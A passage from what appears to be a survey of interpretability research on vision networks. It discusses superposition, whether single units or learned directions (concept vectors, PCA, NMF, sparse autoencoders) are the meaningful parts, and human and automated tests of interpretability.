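Researchers could also train wider versions of the same network. In the lottery above, doubling the number of units to 512 would halve the expected number of shared pairs to about ten. Some sharing would continue however many units they added, whereas sharing caused only by a lack of space should stop once every worthwhile feature has its own unit. A wider network may also learn new features, so researchers would have to track the same features across widths.

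One experiment comes close to this test. Kong and colleagues (2026), whose results Shi and colleagues summarize, split units into a larger number of units with fewer connections each, without increasing the number of nonzero weights. On logic tasks, the units became less polysemantic and accuracy improved, especially where each unit had carried the most features. Convolutional networks also became more accurate. These results would be expected if the original units carried too many features. However, splitting the units at random worked nearly as well, and greater accuracy does not show that the original layer held more features than units.

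Researchers disagree about how strong the evidence for superposition is. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) states that polysemantic units in transformers are a direct consequence of superposition. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) more cautiously calls superposition a widely accepted explanation, and mentions that polysemantic units can also arise by accident. Barez and colleagues call superposition a hypothesis rather than an established fact, even for large language models, where researchers have studied it most. They add that sparse autoencoders, which learn a large set of directions from a layer's activations, can find directions that people understand even if the layer does not use superposition.

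Shi and colleagues, who give the most detailed assessment, consider it only partly answered whether superposition is caused by lack of space or by accident, because each mechanism works in its own experimental setting but nobody has measured how much each contributes in a trained network. They also consider it an open question whether superposition truly describes trained networks or is only a useful way to think about them. None of the trained networks they reviewed comes with the count needed to answer that question.

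The more cautious assessment fits the evidence better, especially for convolutional networks. Results from the small models are a good reason to expect superposition wherever useful features are sparse and outnumber the units, but nobody has shown that conv5 is such a layer. Networks may also differ in whether they rely on superposition. Shi and colleagues cite a study of a transformer that forecasts time series. Giving a sparse autoencoder more directions brought almost no benefit there, and the study's author concluded that the model did not need superposition to perform well.

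## Combinations of units as the meaningful parts

If conv5 represents wheels with a combination of four units, researchers will miss it by studying one unit at a time or trying random directions. One way to search for the combination is to collect images labelled "wheel" and fit the direction that best distinguishes them from other images. The other is to ignore labels and look for directions that describe the layer's activations compactly, in the hope that people will recognize what those directions respond to.

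Researchers can fit a direction to labels for a concept, and a good fit shows that a weighted sum of the units is enough to read the concept. It does not show that the network treats the concept as a separate part, because the researcher chose the concept. Directions found without labels avoid this problem, but every method for finding them assumes something about how features are arranged in the layer and may miss features arranged differently.

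### The best unit against the best mixture

Network Dissection finds the concept that best matches each unit, whereas Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, looked for the best unit for each concept, which makes single units look much worse. They tested an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, using the 682 Broden concepts that have pixel labels. For each concept, they chose the unit with the highest overlap score on one set of images and scored it again on new images.

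They then compared this unit with a weighted mixture of all the units in the layer. At each position, they computed

Σₖ wₖ · 1(Aₖ > Tₖ),

where Aₖ is the activation of unit k, Tₖ is that unit's threshold from Network Dissection, and 1(…) is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. If the sum was positive, they marked the position as part of the concept. They found the weights wₖ by training on labelled pixels.

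A mixture can correct the mistakes of its units. Suppose the mixture for "wheel" gives a weight of 2 to a unit for round things, 1 to a unit for cars and −3 to a unit for clocks. The unit for round things responds to both wheels and clocks, but the mixture gives a wheel on a car a score of 2 + 1 = 3 and a clock a score of 2 − 3 = −1.

Fong and Vedaldi also trained mixtures on a second task, deciding whether a concept appears anywhere in an image. This table gives the share of concepts for which the mixture did at least as well as the best unit:

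| Layer | Marking the concept's pixels | Deciding whether it is in the image |
|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 91.6% | 87.8% |
| conv2 | 86.8% | 90.2% |
| conv3 | 84.0% | 85.0% |
| conv4 | 82.3% | 87.9% |
| conv5 | 75.7% | 88.1% |

These percentages are less impressive than they look, because a single unit is also a mixture, with a weight of zero on every other unit. A mixture with well-chosen weights can never do worse than a single unit on the training images. It can do worse on new images if its weights fit accidents of the training set, which explains most of the exceptions. In conv5, the mixture was worse at the second task for 133 concepts, and 103 of those had 20 or fewer positive training images. The exceptions are therefore not good evidence that those concepts have their own units.

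In networks trained with human labels, combinations of units marked a concept's pixels about two to four times as well as the best single unit. In versions of AlexNet that had learned without human labels, for example by predicting sounds, they did five to six times as well. One reason is that even a concept's best unit is often inactive when the concept is present. For "dog" and "train", the best unit's overlap was zero in many of the images that contained them. A unit that responds to some dogs and little else can pass the test in Network Dissection while missing most dogs.

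Fong and Vedaldi also measured how many units a good mixture needs by retraining it with only the units that had the largest weights. For marking a concept's pixels with conv5 units, performance peaked at 8 units for materials and parts of objects, 16 for whole objects and 128 for colours. For deciding whether a concept was present, about 15 units were nearly enough for scenes, and most other categories stopped improving by 50. Most concepts therefore need several units but far fewer than all 256. The units that match a concept best on their own also tend to get the largest weights. This correlation was significant for 82% of the concepts in conv5, so the list of labelled units is a reasonable guide to what goes into the mixtures.

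Many units were the best match for several concepts. Unit 66 in conv5 responded to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows, which could count as a single feature, "farm animal's torso". Some sharing is unavoidable. The first layer of this version of AlexNet has only 64 units, and each of the 682 concepts must have a best one, so each unit in that layer is the best match for 10.7 concepts on average.

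The fitted directions overlap too. The direction for "dog" has a projection of 0.81 on the direction for "cat", so the two are only about 36 degrees apart. Adding the directions for "grass" and "blue" and subtracting the one for "green" gives a direction whose nearest concept is "sky". But the projection is only 0.17, an angle of about 80 degrees, so the result is close to "sky" only compared with the other concepts.

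### Concept activation vectors

A mixture that finds stripes in photographs of zebras does not show that the network uses stripes to recognize zebras. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, developed a method that tests this. It doesn't need a prepared collection like Broden, since the user defines a concept with a few dozen example images. The steps are:

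1. Collect images of the concept, such as striped objects, and a set of random images.
2. Record the activations of one layer for all of them.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets.
4. Take the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the concept images. This is the concept activation vector, v.
5. For each photograph of a zebra, calculate whether the zebra score would rise if the layer's activations moved slightly along v.

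If f(x) is the layer's activations for image x and s is the function that computes the zebra score from them, the sensitivity in the last step is

S(x) = ∇s(f(x)) · v,

where ∇s lists how fast the score changes with each activation. The result for the whole category is the share of its images with a positive sensitivity:

TCAV score = (number of zebra images with S(x) > 0) / (number of zebra images).

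In the three-unit network from earlier, a probe could read overall brightness even though the score doesn't depend on it. The sensitivity reveals this lack of dependence. The score is 3A − C + D, so ∇s is (3, −1, 1) for every image, and the sensitivity along the direction for overall brightness, (0, 0.71, 0.71), is −0.71 + 0.71 = 0.

In the convolutional networks GoogLeNet and Inception v3, the method showed, as expected, that the concept "red" mattered for fire engines, "striped" for zebras and "Siberian husky" for dogsleds. Kim and colleagues also built a dataset for which they knew roughly what the network relied on, and they report that the scores closely matched that knowledge.

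The main objection is that a linear classifier can find a direction for almost any set of images. For a convolutional layer, the method uses the activations at all positions, which would be 43,264 numbers in conv5. With 30 concept images and 30 random ones, there are far more dimensions than images, so some direction will almost certainly separate the two sets perfectly, even if the concept images were also chosen at random. Kim and colleagues raise this problem themselves.

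They address this problem with a statistical test. They train the classifier many times, typically 500, with different random images each time, and compare the resulting TCAV scores with 0.5. A meaningless direction should raise the zebra score about as often as it lowers it, so its average TCAV score should be close to 0.5. If the average differs significantly from 0.5, they accept that the concept is related to the category.

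This answers the worry about random directions well, but a significant result doesn't mean a strong effect. If the 500 scores had a standard deviation of 0.3, an average of 0.54 would already be significant. The score also doesn't depend on how large each sensitivity is. Suppose the example images for "bright" happened to be slightly brighter on the left, which tilted the direction for brightness in the three-unit network to (0.1, 0.7, 0.7). The sensitivity would then be 0.3 − 0.7 + 0.7 = 0.3 for every image, so the TCAV score would be 1, the highest possible, even though the network doesn't use brightness.

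Repeating the training with new random images would not fix this, because the tilt comes from the concept images. A direction can pick up other features common in its examples. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by a direction for "CEO", the top three were pinstripes, probably because of the suits and ties CEOs wear. A researcher who wanted to know whether a pneumonia network relied on the metal token would therefore have to choose X-rays that differed in the token and as little else as possible.

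Even a perfect test could not show whether the network has a separate part for the concept, because a sum of two directions, such as "dog or cat", could also pass it.

### Faces, units and principal components

Labels can also show what information single units lack. In *Single Unit Status in Deep Convolutional Neural Network Codes for Face Identification* (2020), Parde, Hill and colleagues studied a convolutional network trained to recognize people. They recorded how its 512 top-layer units responded to 22,357 images of 3,531 people, and measured how much each unit's response depended on the person's identity, the person's gender and the angle of the face.

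| Property | Units with a significant difference | Average share of a unit's variance | Result with all 512 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 100% | 69.1% | AUC close to 1.0 |
| Gender | 71.5% | 0.45% | 91.1% correct |
| Viewpoint | 54.7% | 0.20% | Within 7.35 degrees |

Identity was easy to predict from a few units. Sixteen units chosen at random gave an AUC of 0.95, and two gave 0.72. Predicting gender and viewpoint took many more, and viewpoint predictions from 32 units were no better than chance. Gender explained at most 4.1% of the variance in any unit, so no single unit in this layer is a gender detector, though a weighted sum of all 512 predicts gender well.

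Parde and colleagues then applied principal component analysis (PCA), which chooses directions without using labels. It finds the direction along which the activation vectors vary most, then the perpendicular direction along which they vary most, and so on. For example, if two units always respond in a ratio of four to three, producing vectors such as (4, 3) and (8, 6), a single component along (0.8, 0.6) captures all the variance. The first unit accounts for 64% of that variance and the second for 36%.

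In the face network, roughly the first 150 components carried most of the information about identity. Gender was strongest around components 2 to 10 and 164 to 202, and viewpoint around 220 to 230. The researchers conclude that every unit mixes all three properties and that the meaningful parts are directions, which are combinations of units.

Parde and colleagues have only indirect evidence that every unit carries useful information about gender. In their own significance test, more than a quarter of the units did not distinguish gender. They base the claim on the finding that each unit's axis overlapped about equally with the components for identity, gender and viewpoint. A random direction would probably do the same, so this finding shows only that the axes are not aligned with the components. The components also separate the three properties only roughly. Parde and colleagues made their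 predictions from groups of 30 components, and no single component stood for gender.

### What components and factors can find

In *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability* (2025), Dey, Taylor and colleagues argue that researchers should use principal components instead of units to explain AlexNet. In the network's first fully connected layer, 42 components account for 80% of the variance in the activations. Reaching the same share with single units requires the 2,782 with the highest variance, about two thirds of the layer. Participants in a 22-person study also found the components easier to interpret on average.

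The figure of 42 helps anyone deciding how many components to examine, but components were bound to do better in this comparison. PCA chooses the directions that capture the most variance, so no other 42 perpendicular directions could capture more.

In a second experiment, Dey and colleagues tested what the network uses. They removed components from AlexNet in order of variance and measured the loss of accuracy, then did the same with units. In most layers, removing components reduced accuracy more. But removing 42 components from the fully connected layer takes away 80% of its variance, far more than removing 42 units does. A test of whether components are more important in themselves would have to remove equal amounts of variance in both cases.

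Components must also be perpendicular, so they cannot match every feature if features overlap, as in the example with cat, car and tree, whose directions lie 120 degrees apart. PCA may not match even one of them. If the three features are independent and equally common, the activation vectors vary by the same amount in every direction of the plane, so any two perpendicular directions are equally good components. A feature can also be important without causing much variance. A metal token that appears in few X-rays might strongly influence a pneumonia score but still be among the last components.

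*Non-negative matrix factorization* (NMF) describes each activation vector as a sum of a few parts. The parts need not be perpendicular, but neither they nor their amounts may be negative. For example, (4, 5) is 5 × (0.8, 0.6) + 2 × (0, 1). Because nothing can cancel out, the parts add up as wheels and windows add up to a car. The method suits conv5, whose activations are never negative, but not the vectors passed between the blocks of a vision transformer.

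The result depends on how many parts the researcher allows. With 256 parts, NMF could return the single units of conv5, since they already describe every activation vector perfectly. With fewer parts, NMF has to combine units, whether or not the network does.

An artificial test suggests how much these requirements matter. In *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks*, Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020) built a layer of 28 edge filters that differed in three known ways: the spacing of the edges, their angle, and which side was dark. PCA recovered the spacing and the dark side but missed the angle, and NMF recovered none of the three. Independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent directions that need not be perpendicular, recovered all three. In the first two layers of InceptionV1, it also found all seven properties that the researchers expected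 from earlier studies of single units, while PCA missed two in the first layer and one in the second. The researchers judged the matches by looking at pictures, and they warn that people tend to notice the changes they expect.

Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, point out that several such methods solve the same problem under different restrictions. All of them try to minimize

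‖A − ZDᵀ‖²,

where each row of A is an activation vector, D contains the directions and Z says how much of each direction to use.

| Method | Restriction |
|---|---|
| k-means clustering | Each activation vector uses exactly one direction |
| PCA | The directions are perpendicular |
| NMF | No negative numbers in D or Z |
| Sparse autoencoder | A small network computes Z, and only a few amounts are above zero |

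### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is the only method in this table that aims to find many more directions than the layer has units while using only a few at a time. This is the arrangement that superposition predicts. It is a separate network, trained on activation vectors from the network under study, whose own weights stay fixed. In the notation of the earlier probe, where h is an activation vector, it computes

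z = ReLU(Wh + b)

ĥ = Dz + c.

The first line, the encoder, turns h into a long list of amounts z, one for each direction in the dictionary D. The second line, the decoder, adds up the directions in those amounts to get ĥ, a reconstruction of h. W, D, b and c are all learned. Training reduces

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ.

The left term is the squared reconstruction error. Without it, the autoencoder could set every amount to zero. The sum on the right grows with the total amount used, so it favours descriptions that need few directions, and λ sets how strongly. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) also limits each direction to a length of at most 1. Otherwise the autoencoder could shrink the penalty by making every direction ten times as long and every amount a tenth as large, without making the description any simpler.

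The three overlapping features show why the penalty helps. The vector for a cat is (0.87, 0.5). An autoencoder whose directions lie along the axes needs amounts of 0.87 and 0.5, a total of 1.37. One that has learned the cat direction needs only a single amount of 1. Both reconstruct the vector perfectly, but the second has a smaller penalty, so training favours the cat direction.

However, the penalty makes the autoencoder underestimate how strong a feature is. With only the cat feature active, the loss is (1 − z)² + λz, which is smallest at z = 1 − λ/2 instead of the true value of 1. The penalty can also merge features that the network keeps separate. Suppose a network represents wheels along (1, 0) and car bodies along (0, 1), and the two always appear together. Using both directions gives a total activation of 1 + 1 = 2, while using the single direction (0.71, 0.71) gives 1.41. The penalty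 therefore favors a single "car with wheels" direction, even if later layers use wheels and car bodies for different purposes.

Many recent autoencoders avoid the first of these effects with a rule called TopK. They keep the K largest amounts, set the rest to zero and drop the penalty. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (Bozoukov, 2025) applied this to a convolutional network with K = 32 and 16 times as many directions as the layer had units. For conv5 of AlexNet, that would mean 4,096 directions. Bozoukov trained each autoencoder on about a billion activation vectors, taking the ten longest from each photograph because most of the others came from the background. This saves computation, but the autoencoders may miss features that the network uses to recognize backgrounds.

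In the middle layers of InceptionV1, he found directions that responded to animals facing left or right, parts of animals and breeds of dog. These layers have parallel branches with filters of different sizes. In one of these layers, directions for animal parts typically had 40% to 60% of their weight in the branch with 5 by 5 filters, so they combine units, but not evenly across the layer. His evidence is a set of selected examples, which shows that such directions exist but not how common they are.

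### Retraining and random weights

If a layer has one correct set of features, two autoencoders trained on it should find the same directions. Fel and colleagues tested this by training autoencoders on the same data from different random starting weights. They paired each direction in one autoencoder's dictionary with a direction in the other's, choosing the pairs that maximized the average projection of one direction on the other. An average of 1 means that the dictionaries contain the same directions, though possibly in a different order.

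For a TopK autoencoder trained on DINOv2, a vision transformer that learns from images without labels, the score was only about 0.5. Fel and colleagues take this to mean, as a first approximation, that half of the directions stay the same and the other half are new. But an average of 0.5 would also result if every direction had turned by 60 degrees. One of their examples falls between unchanged and new, since the second most important direction for "rabbit" in one run had a projection of 0.58 with its closest partner, an angle of about 55 degrees.

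*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) reports that retraining a dictionary on a language model also gives different directions. Directions that appeared in only one run were often as easy to interpret as many others, so each run seems to miss some real features. This favours a milder explanation of the instability, that the model has more features than one dictionary holds and each run finds a different selection. Smaller dictionaries shared a larger fraction of their directions across runs, perhaps because they have room only for the most prominent features.

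Fel and colleagues found that older methods such as NMF are more stable but reconstruct the activations less well with the same number of active directions. They tested three vision transformers and ConvNeXt, a convolutional network. Their solution is to require each direction in the dictionary to be a weighted average of real activation vectors, with no negative weights. A version that lets the directions differ slightly from these averages was about as stable as the older methods and reconstructed the activations about as well as an ordinary autoencoder.

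Directions must be stable to count as the parts of the network, but stability isn't enough. A method that always returned the single units would have a perfect stability score of 1, whether or not the units meant anything. Fel and colleagues also tested whether the dictionaries contained the directions that a classifier uses and whether they could separate artificial mixtures of images. Their method did better on these tests too.

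Another check is to compare a trained autoencoder with one whose weights are random. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) does this for CLIP ViT-B/32, a vision transformer trained to match images with captions. In layers 3 and 9, some trained directions responded to clearer concepts than the random ones did. In layers 5 and 7, many trained directions were ambiguous, and the paper concludes that the difference from random directions is "not always sharp". In language models, autoencoders with some weights frozen at random values came within 10% of fully trained ones on tests of reconstructing activations, probing and changing the model's behaviour. Good results on these tests are therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the model's own features.

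This comparison randomizes the autoencoder but leaves the vision network trained. The test that Adebayo and colleagues used for heatmaps randomizes the vision network instead. Photographs are full of edges, textures and repeated shapes, and even random filters preserve some of that structure. An autoencoder trained on an AlexNet with random weights might therefore also find directions that people recognize. Without that comparison, we cannot tell how many of the directions reflect what the network learned rather than what photographs look like.

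### The arrangement each autoencoder assumes

Hindupur and colleagues argue that different types of autoencoder find different features because each is built on a particular assumption about how features are arranged. With a ReLU encoder, a direction becomes active when a weighted sum of the units exceeds a threshold, so it can isolate only a feature that a flat boundary separates from everything else.

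As described earlier, one of AlexNet's units responded strongly to horses and more weakly to other brown things. Suppose horses have projections of about 9 along some direction, and other brown things have projections of about 3. A ReLU encoder can isolate the horses with a threshold of 6, but it cannot isolate the other brown things along this direction, because any threshold low enough to include them also includes the horses. In a TopK encoder without biases, doubling an activation vector doubles every amount and leaves the same K on top, so the choice of directions depends only on the vector's angle. The encoder would therefore use the same directions for horses and other brown things if their vectors differed only in length.

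TopK also uses the same number of directions for every input. Hindupur and colleagues tested this with five artificial concepts that varied along 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. The TopK autoencoder explained 80% of the variation in a concept only if K was larger than the concept's number of dimensions, so a single K was too small for some concepts or larger than others needed. ReLU autoencoders adapted better. But in another artificial test, the ReLU autoencoders scored no more than 0.5 on a concept that a flat boundary could not separate from the others. A score of 1 would mean that a direction was active for every example of the concept and for nothing else.

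The researchers then designed an autoencoder without either restriction, called SpaDE. It stores points in the space of activations and describes each activation vector by the points closest to it, and the number of points can vary from one vector to the next. With one point at 3 and another at 9, it could separate the horses from the other brown things. The researchers also compared four types of autoencoder on DINOv2, using photographs from ten ImageNet categories. SpaDE's best directions matched the categories most closely, and they matched a few perfectly, including the French horn and the gas pump.

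This result supports the argument that the type of autoencoder matters, but the test suits SpaDE. The ten categories are mutually exclusive, so sorting activation vectors by the nearest stored point is a natural way to separate them. A position in conv5, however, may respond to a wheel, a face and some grass at once. Hindupur and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only mutually exclusive concepts. They add that SpaDE may split one concept into many special cases, and that it makes its own assumption, that distance separates features.

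To choose the right autoencoder for conv5, a researcher would need to know how that layer's features are arranged, which is much of what the autoencoder is supposed to reveal. The researcher could train several types on the same layer and put most trust in the directions they all find, but this would discard any feature that only one type can detect.

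## Whether people understand units or combinations better

Researchers who prefer learned directions to single units often argue that people find the directions easier to understand. Most of them test this by showing a person examples of what a unit or direction responds to, then asking how it will respond to a new image, so that the result does not depend on whether a set of pictures seems to make sense. This is a stricter test than the one for AlexNet's units, where raters only had to agree that a phrase fitted the patches in front of them.

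### The forced-choice task

Judy Borowski and colleagues introduced the standard version of the test in 2021, using units of GoogLeNet. One side of the screen shows nine images that strongly activate a unit, and the other side shows nine that barely activate it. Between them are two new photographs, and the participant chooses the one they think activates the unit more. A participant who guesses at random would be right 50% of the time on average.

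The 18 examples can be photographs or synthesized images. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) report in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* that Borowski's team tried both and concluded that photographs helped people more. Synthesized images still helped more than no images.

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) used the task to test whether larger or newer networks are easier to understand. Larger networks might be easier because, with more units, they might not need to store several features in each. The researchers tested seven convolutional networks and two vision transformers. The networks ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million, and some had learned from about 400 million images instead of ImageNet's one million. For each network, the researchers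 picked 84 units at random and had 30 people judge each unit.

With photographs as examples, people chose correctly about 80% of the time for every network. None of the networks was easier to understand than GoogLeNet, the oldest, and ConvNeXt and the vision transformers were slightly harder. People did better with photographs than with synthesized images for every network tested with both, including a ResNet-50 trained to withstand small malicious changes to its input. Synthesized images were more helpful for that network, though, than for the ordinary ResNet-50.

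These results are evidence against the hope that making networks larger will be enough to make their units understandable. They are weaker evidence about superposition, because a larger network may also learn more features and so represent just as many per unit as a small one.

An accuracy of 80% also overstates people's understanding, because the two new photographs were the most and least activating in the whole dataset. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test on two ResNet-50s with less extreme photographs, starting at the 99th percentile of a unit's activations. Accuracy dropped sharply even there, and with synthesized examples it fell almost to chance. The units people understood best in the easy version were not reliably the ones they understood best in the harder versions.

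The researchers checked whether the harder photographs belonged to a different kind of response, one the examples did not illustrate, and found that activations tapered off smoothly, without a separate peak at the top. But what a unit responds to can change even if its activations taper smoothly. In *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) generated images that activated one learned direction to different degrees. At moderate levels the images showed surfaces and lines like those of a tennis court, and at high levels they showed a tennis ball. Someone who had seen only the balls would have trouble predicting the response to an empty court.

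### Units against learned directions

Colin and colleagues (2024) used the forced-choice task to compare units with learned directions in two convolutional networks, ResNet-50 and VGG16. They chose 80 units in each network and found a partner for every unit:

1. Collect the 300 photographs that activate the unit most.
2. Apply non-negative matrix factorization to the activations of the unit's whole layer for these photographs, to get ten directions.
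3. Keep the direction that is most often the strongest of the ten across the 300 photographs.

The researchers recruited 481 people online and analysed the answers of the 392 who passed the checks. Each person judged either 40 units or 40 directions.

In the first experiment, the researchers noticed that participants could pick the right photograph without knowing what the unit responds to. If the weakly activating images all showed monkeys and one of the two new photographs also showed a monkey, the other had to be the answer. For the second and third experiments, the researchers therefore chose weakly activating images from the same or related ImageNet categories as the strongly activating ones.

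| Experiment | Correct with units | Correct with directions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 78.8% | 83.5% | 4.7 points |
| ResNet-50, matched categories | 76.2% | 85.1% | 8.9 points |
| VGG16, matched categories | 77.1% | 81.5% | 4.4 points |

People did moderately better with directions than with units, and the difference was statistically significant in all three experiments. Directions reduced the number of wrong answers by 37% in the second experiment and by about 20% in the other two. A standard measure of effect size, the test statistic z divided by the square root of the number of participants, was 0.27, 0.42 and 0.22. By convention, 0.1 is small, 0.3 is medium and 0.5 is large. People also did much better than chance with units.

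Part of the advantage may come from how the researchers chose the directions. Suppose that 200 of a unit's top 300 photographs show cats and 100 show cars. The procedure would probably return a direction for cats, whose top photographs are easy to recognize because they don't include the cars. A full account of the unit would need a second direction for cars. People may understand the direction better partly because it covers less of what the unit does. Each direction also comes from a set of 300 photographs, and Colin and colleagues (2024) leave tests of directions learned from a layer's activations in general to future work.

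They also report that the advantage of directions over units grows with depth. People understood directions better in deeper layers of both networks, with correlations of 0.35 for ResNet-50 and 0.38 for VGG16, while the correlations for units were not significant. But the correlation for units in VGG16 was 0.24, and with only 80 units, chance could easily produce the difference between 0.24 and 0.38.

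The choice between units and directions affected which network looked easier to understand. With units, the two networks were about equal. With directions, ResNet-50 was significantly ahead. The researchers think that ResNet-50 uses more superposition, which would make its units look worse than its features really are. Their evidence is a measure of how close a direction d is to a single unit in a layer of p units,

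(√p − ‖d‖₁/‖d‖₂) / (√p − 1),

where ‖d‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights and ‖d‖₂ is the length of the direction. The score is 1 if all the weight is on one unit and 0 if every unit has the same weight. The average was 0.40 for ResNet-50 and 0.45 for VGG16. In a layer of 256 units, a direction spread evenly over 100 units would score 0.40 and one spread evenly over 86 would score 0.45, so both networks' directions are far from single units and the difference between them is modest. The measure also does not count a layer's features, so it can't establish superposition.

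### What automated judges can show

Experiments with people are expensive. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would cost about $25,000. Several teams have therefore tried to replace the participants with a program.

Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, score a unit or direction by how similar the five images that activate it most are. They measure similarity by comparing the activations two images cause in another convolutional network. To check that this measure matches human judgement, they used it to predict the answers people had given in the forced-choice task for ResNet-50. The AUC reached 0.71 in early layers and was lower in later ones.

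They then studied an early layer of a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10. Directions found by k-means clustering had more similar top images than the layer's 256 units or directions found by PCA, NMF and a sparse autoencoder. However, the human answers used to check this similarity score covered only units, so nobody had tested whether the score matched people's judgments of directions. Clustering also groups images that produce similar activations in the network, which gives it an advantage on a test of similarity. The directions' advantage was largest when similarity was judged by average colour, which shows only a limited kind of understanding.

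In *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024), Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel automated the forced-choice task and reported that the results correlate highly with people's. By their score, VGG16's units are slightly more interpretable than ResNet-50's. Colin and colleagues found the opposite ranking for directions, but the two findings don't conflict because the score covers only units.

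A pilot experiment by Zhou, Luo and colleagues compared units and directions using a language model as the judge. The network, which they call "DINOv3 ResNeXt Large", appears to be convolutional. They picked 100 units and 100 sparse autoencoder directions at random and generated four images that strongly activated each. GPT-5.4 rated each set of four images from 1 to 4 for how clearly they showed a shared concept. The average was 2.24 for units and 2.90 for directions, and 28% of the units and 74% of the directions scored above 2.5.

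This is a large difference, but GPT-5.4 only rated how clear a set of generated images looked and did not have to predict anything. The researchers had also designed their image generator with autoencoder directions in mind. Such ratings also vary a lot between judges. In another part of the study, four people rated images from the same generator, all for directions, and their averages ranged from 2.31 to 3.57. That range is wider than the gap between units and directions in the pilot, although a single judge who rates both, as GPT-5.4 did, can still detect a difference.

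A language model can also take a prediction test. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) developed one for autoencoders trained on three vision transformers. They divide each image into 16 squares and have a program describe each square in words. A language model reads the descriptions and a direction's activations for five images, and guesses which concept the direction represents. It then predicts the activations for ten new images from their descriptions alone. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. When they shuffled the descriptions in one test, the average score fell from 0.35 to about zero, so the language model was using the content of the descriptions.

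To see whether this score reflects human understanding, Chiaburu and colleagues had 16 people do a similar task for two directions, one for branches and one for water. Across 14 images, the correlation between the language model's scores and people's was 0.62, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.87, so the agreement could be anything from weak to strong. For both directions, the language model also predicted activations better than the average person, so a direction could get a high score without being easy for people to understand.

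Other automatic scores for the same autoencoders gave different results. One of them, like Klindt's, depends on how similar the images that activate a direction are, and it did not correlate with the language model's score. Automatic scores are useful for choosing which of several thousand directions to examine first. But before researchers conclude from such a score that people understand directions better than units, they need to check that it matches how well people understand both. The evidence so far covers only units or a couple of directions.

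### Right answers without understanding

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) found in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* that people can do better than chance in the forced-choice task without any useful examples of what a unit responds to. They replaced the strongly activating images with photographs from the middle of the unit's range, around rank 25,000 out of 50,000. These photographs reveal almost nothing about the unit, so people should have been right half the time, but they were right 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 (62 people) and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer (46 people).

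People could still see the weakly activating images and use them to rule out an answer. In one trial, these images made it obvious that the unit did not detect corn, though it was hard to say what it did detect.

In the original experiment by Zimmermann and colleagues, people scored 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32. But ViT-B/32 is further above its new baseline, by about 26 points (27 in the paper) compared with 23 for ResNet-50.

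The reversal depends on how we correct for the baseline, because a higher baseline also leaves less room for improvement. People gained 23 of the 40 points available for ResNet-50 (57.5%) and 26.4 of the 46.4 available for ViT-B/32 (56.9%), so the two networks are practically tied by this measure. The experiment is therefore a better reason to distrust small differences in raw scores than to call ViT-B/32 easier to understand.

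The same problem could affect the comparison of units with directions, since nobody has measured how often people would be right about directions without useful examples. If directions made it easier to rule out the wrong photograph, some of their advantage would not come from understanding. As some evidence against this, the advantage of directions grew from 4.7 to 8.9 points when the researchers matched the image categories for ResNet-50, which should have made elimination harder. But they report that a manual check of the trials suggested the matching had only partly worked.

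### Pointing and describing

Colin and colleagues (2026) replaced the forced choice with two tasks in which people can't reach the answer by ruling out a wrong option. In both tasks, people see a synthesized image, nine photographs that strongly activate a direction, and heat maps showing where in each photograph the direction is active.

In the *localizability* task, they click on the place in a new photograph where they expect the direction to be active. The score depends on how the heat map's value at that place ranks among all the pixels. Heat maps vary in how spread out they are, so the researchers adjust the scale so that a click on a pixel of average value scores 50. Suppose that the average value is higher than 60% of the pixels. A click on a pixel that is higher than 90% of them scores

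50 + 50 × (90 − 60)/(100 − 60) = 87.5.

In the *semanticity* task, people describe the direction in their own words and rate their confidence from 1 to 5. A program that compares text with images measures each description's *plausibility*, meaning how well it fits the most active regions of the photographs. Another program measures the similarity between different people's descriptions of the same direction.

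The researchers used the tasks on sparse autoencoder directions from six vision transformers. Two had learned from labelled photographs, and the other four were *foundation models*, which developers train on very large collections of images, often without labels, and then adapt to many uses. All except ViT-S were about the same size. The analysis covered about 13,400 answers from 377 people.

| Model | Learned from | Localizability | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
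|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | Labelled images | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | Labelled images | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | Images alone | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | Images alone | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | Images with text | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | Images with text | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

On both tasks, people understood the directions of every foundation model less well than those of ViT-B, the supervised model of the same size. They were most confident about DINOv2, although it had the lowest scores for localizability and agreement, which is a good reason not to rely on people's own reports to measure their understanding.

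The size of the gap depends partly on the heat maps, which are treated as the correct answer in the localizability task. When the researchers scored the same clicks with a different heat-map method, ViT-B was still first, but its lead over DINOv3 shrank from 6.4 points to 1.4. Its lead over SigLIP remained large, at 16 points.

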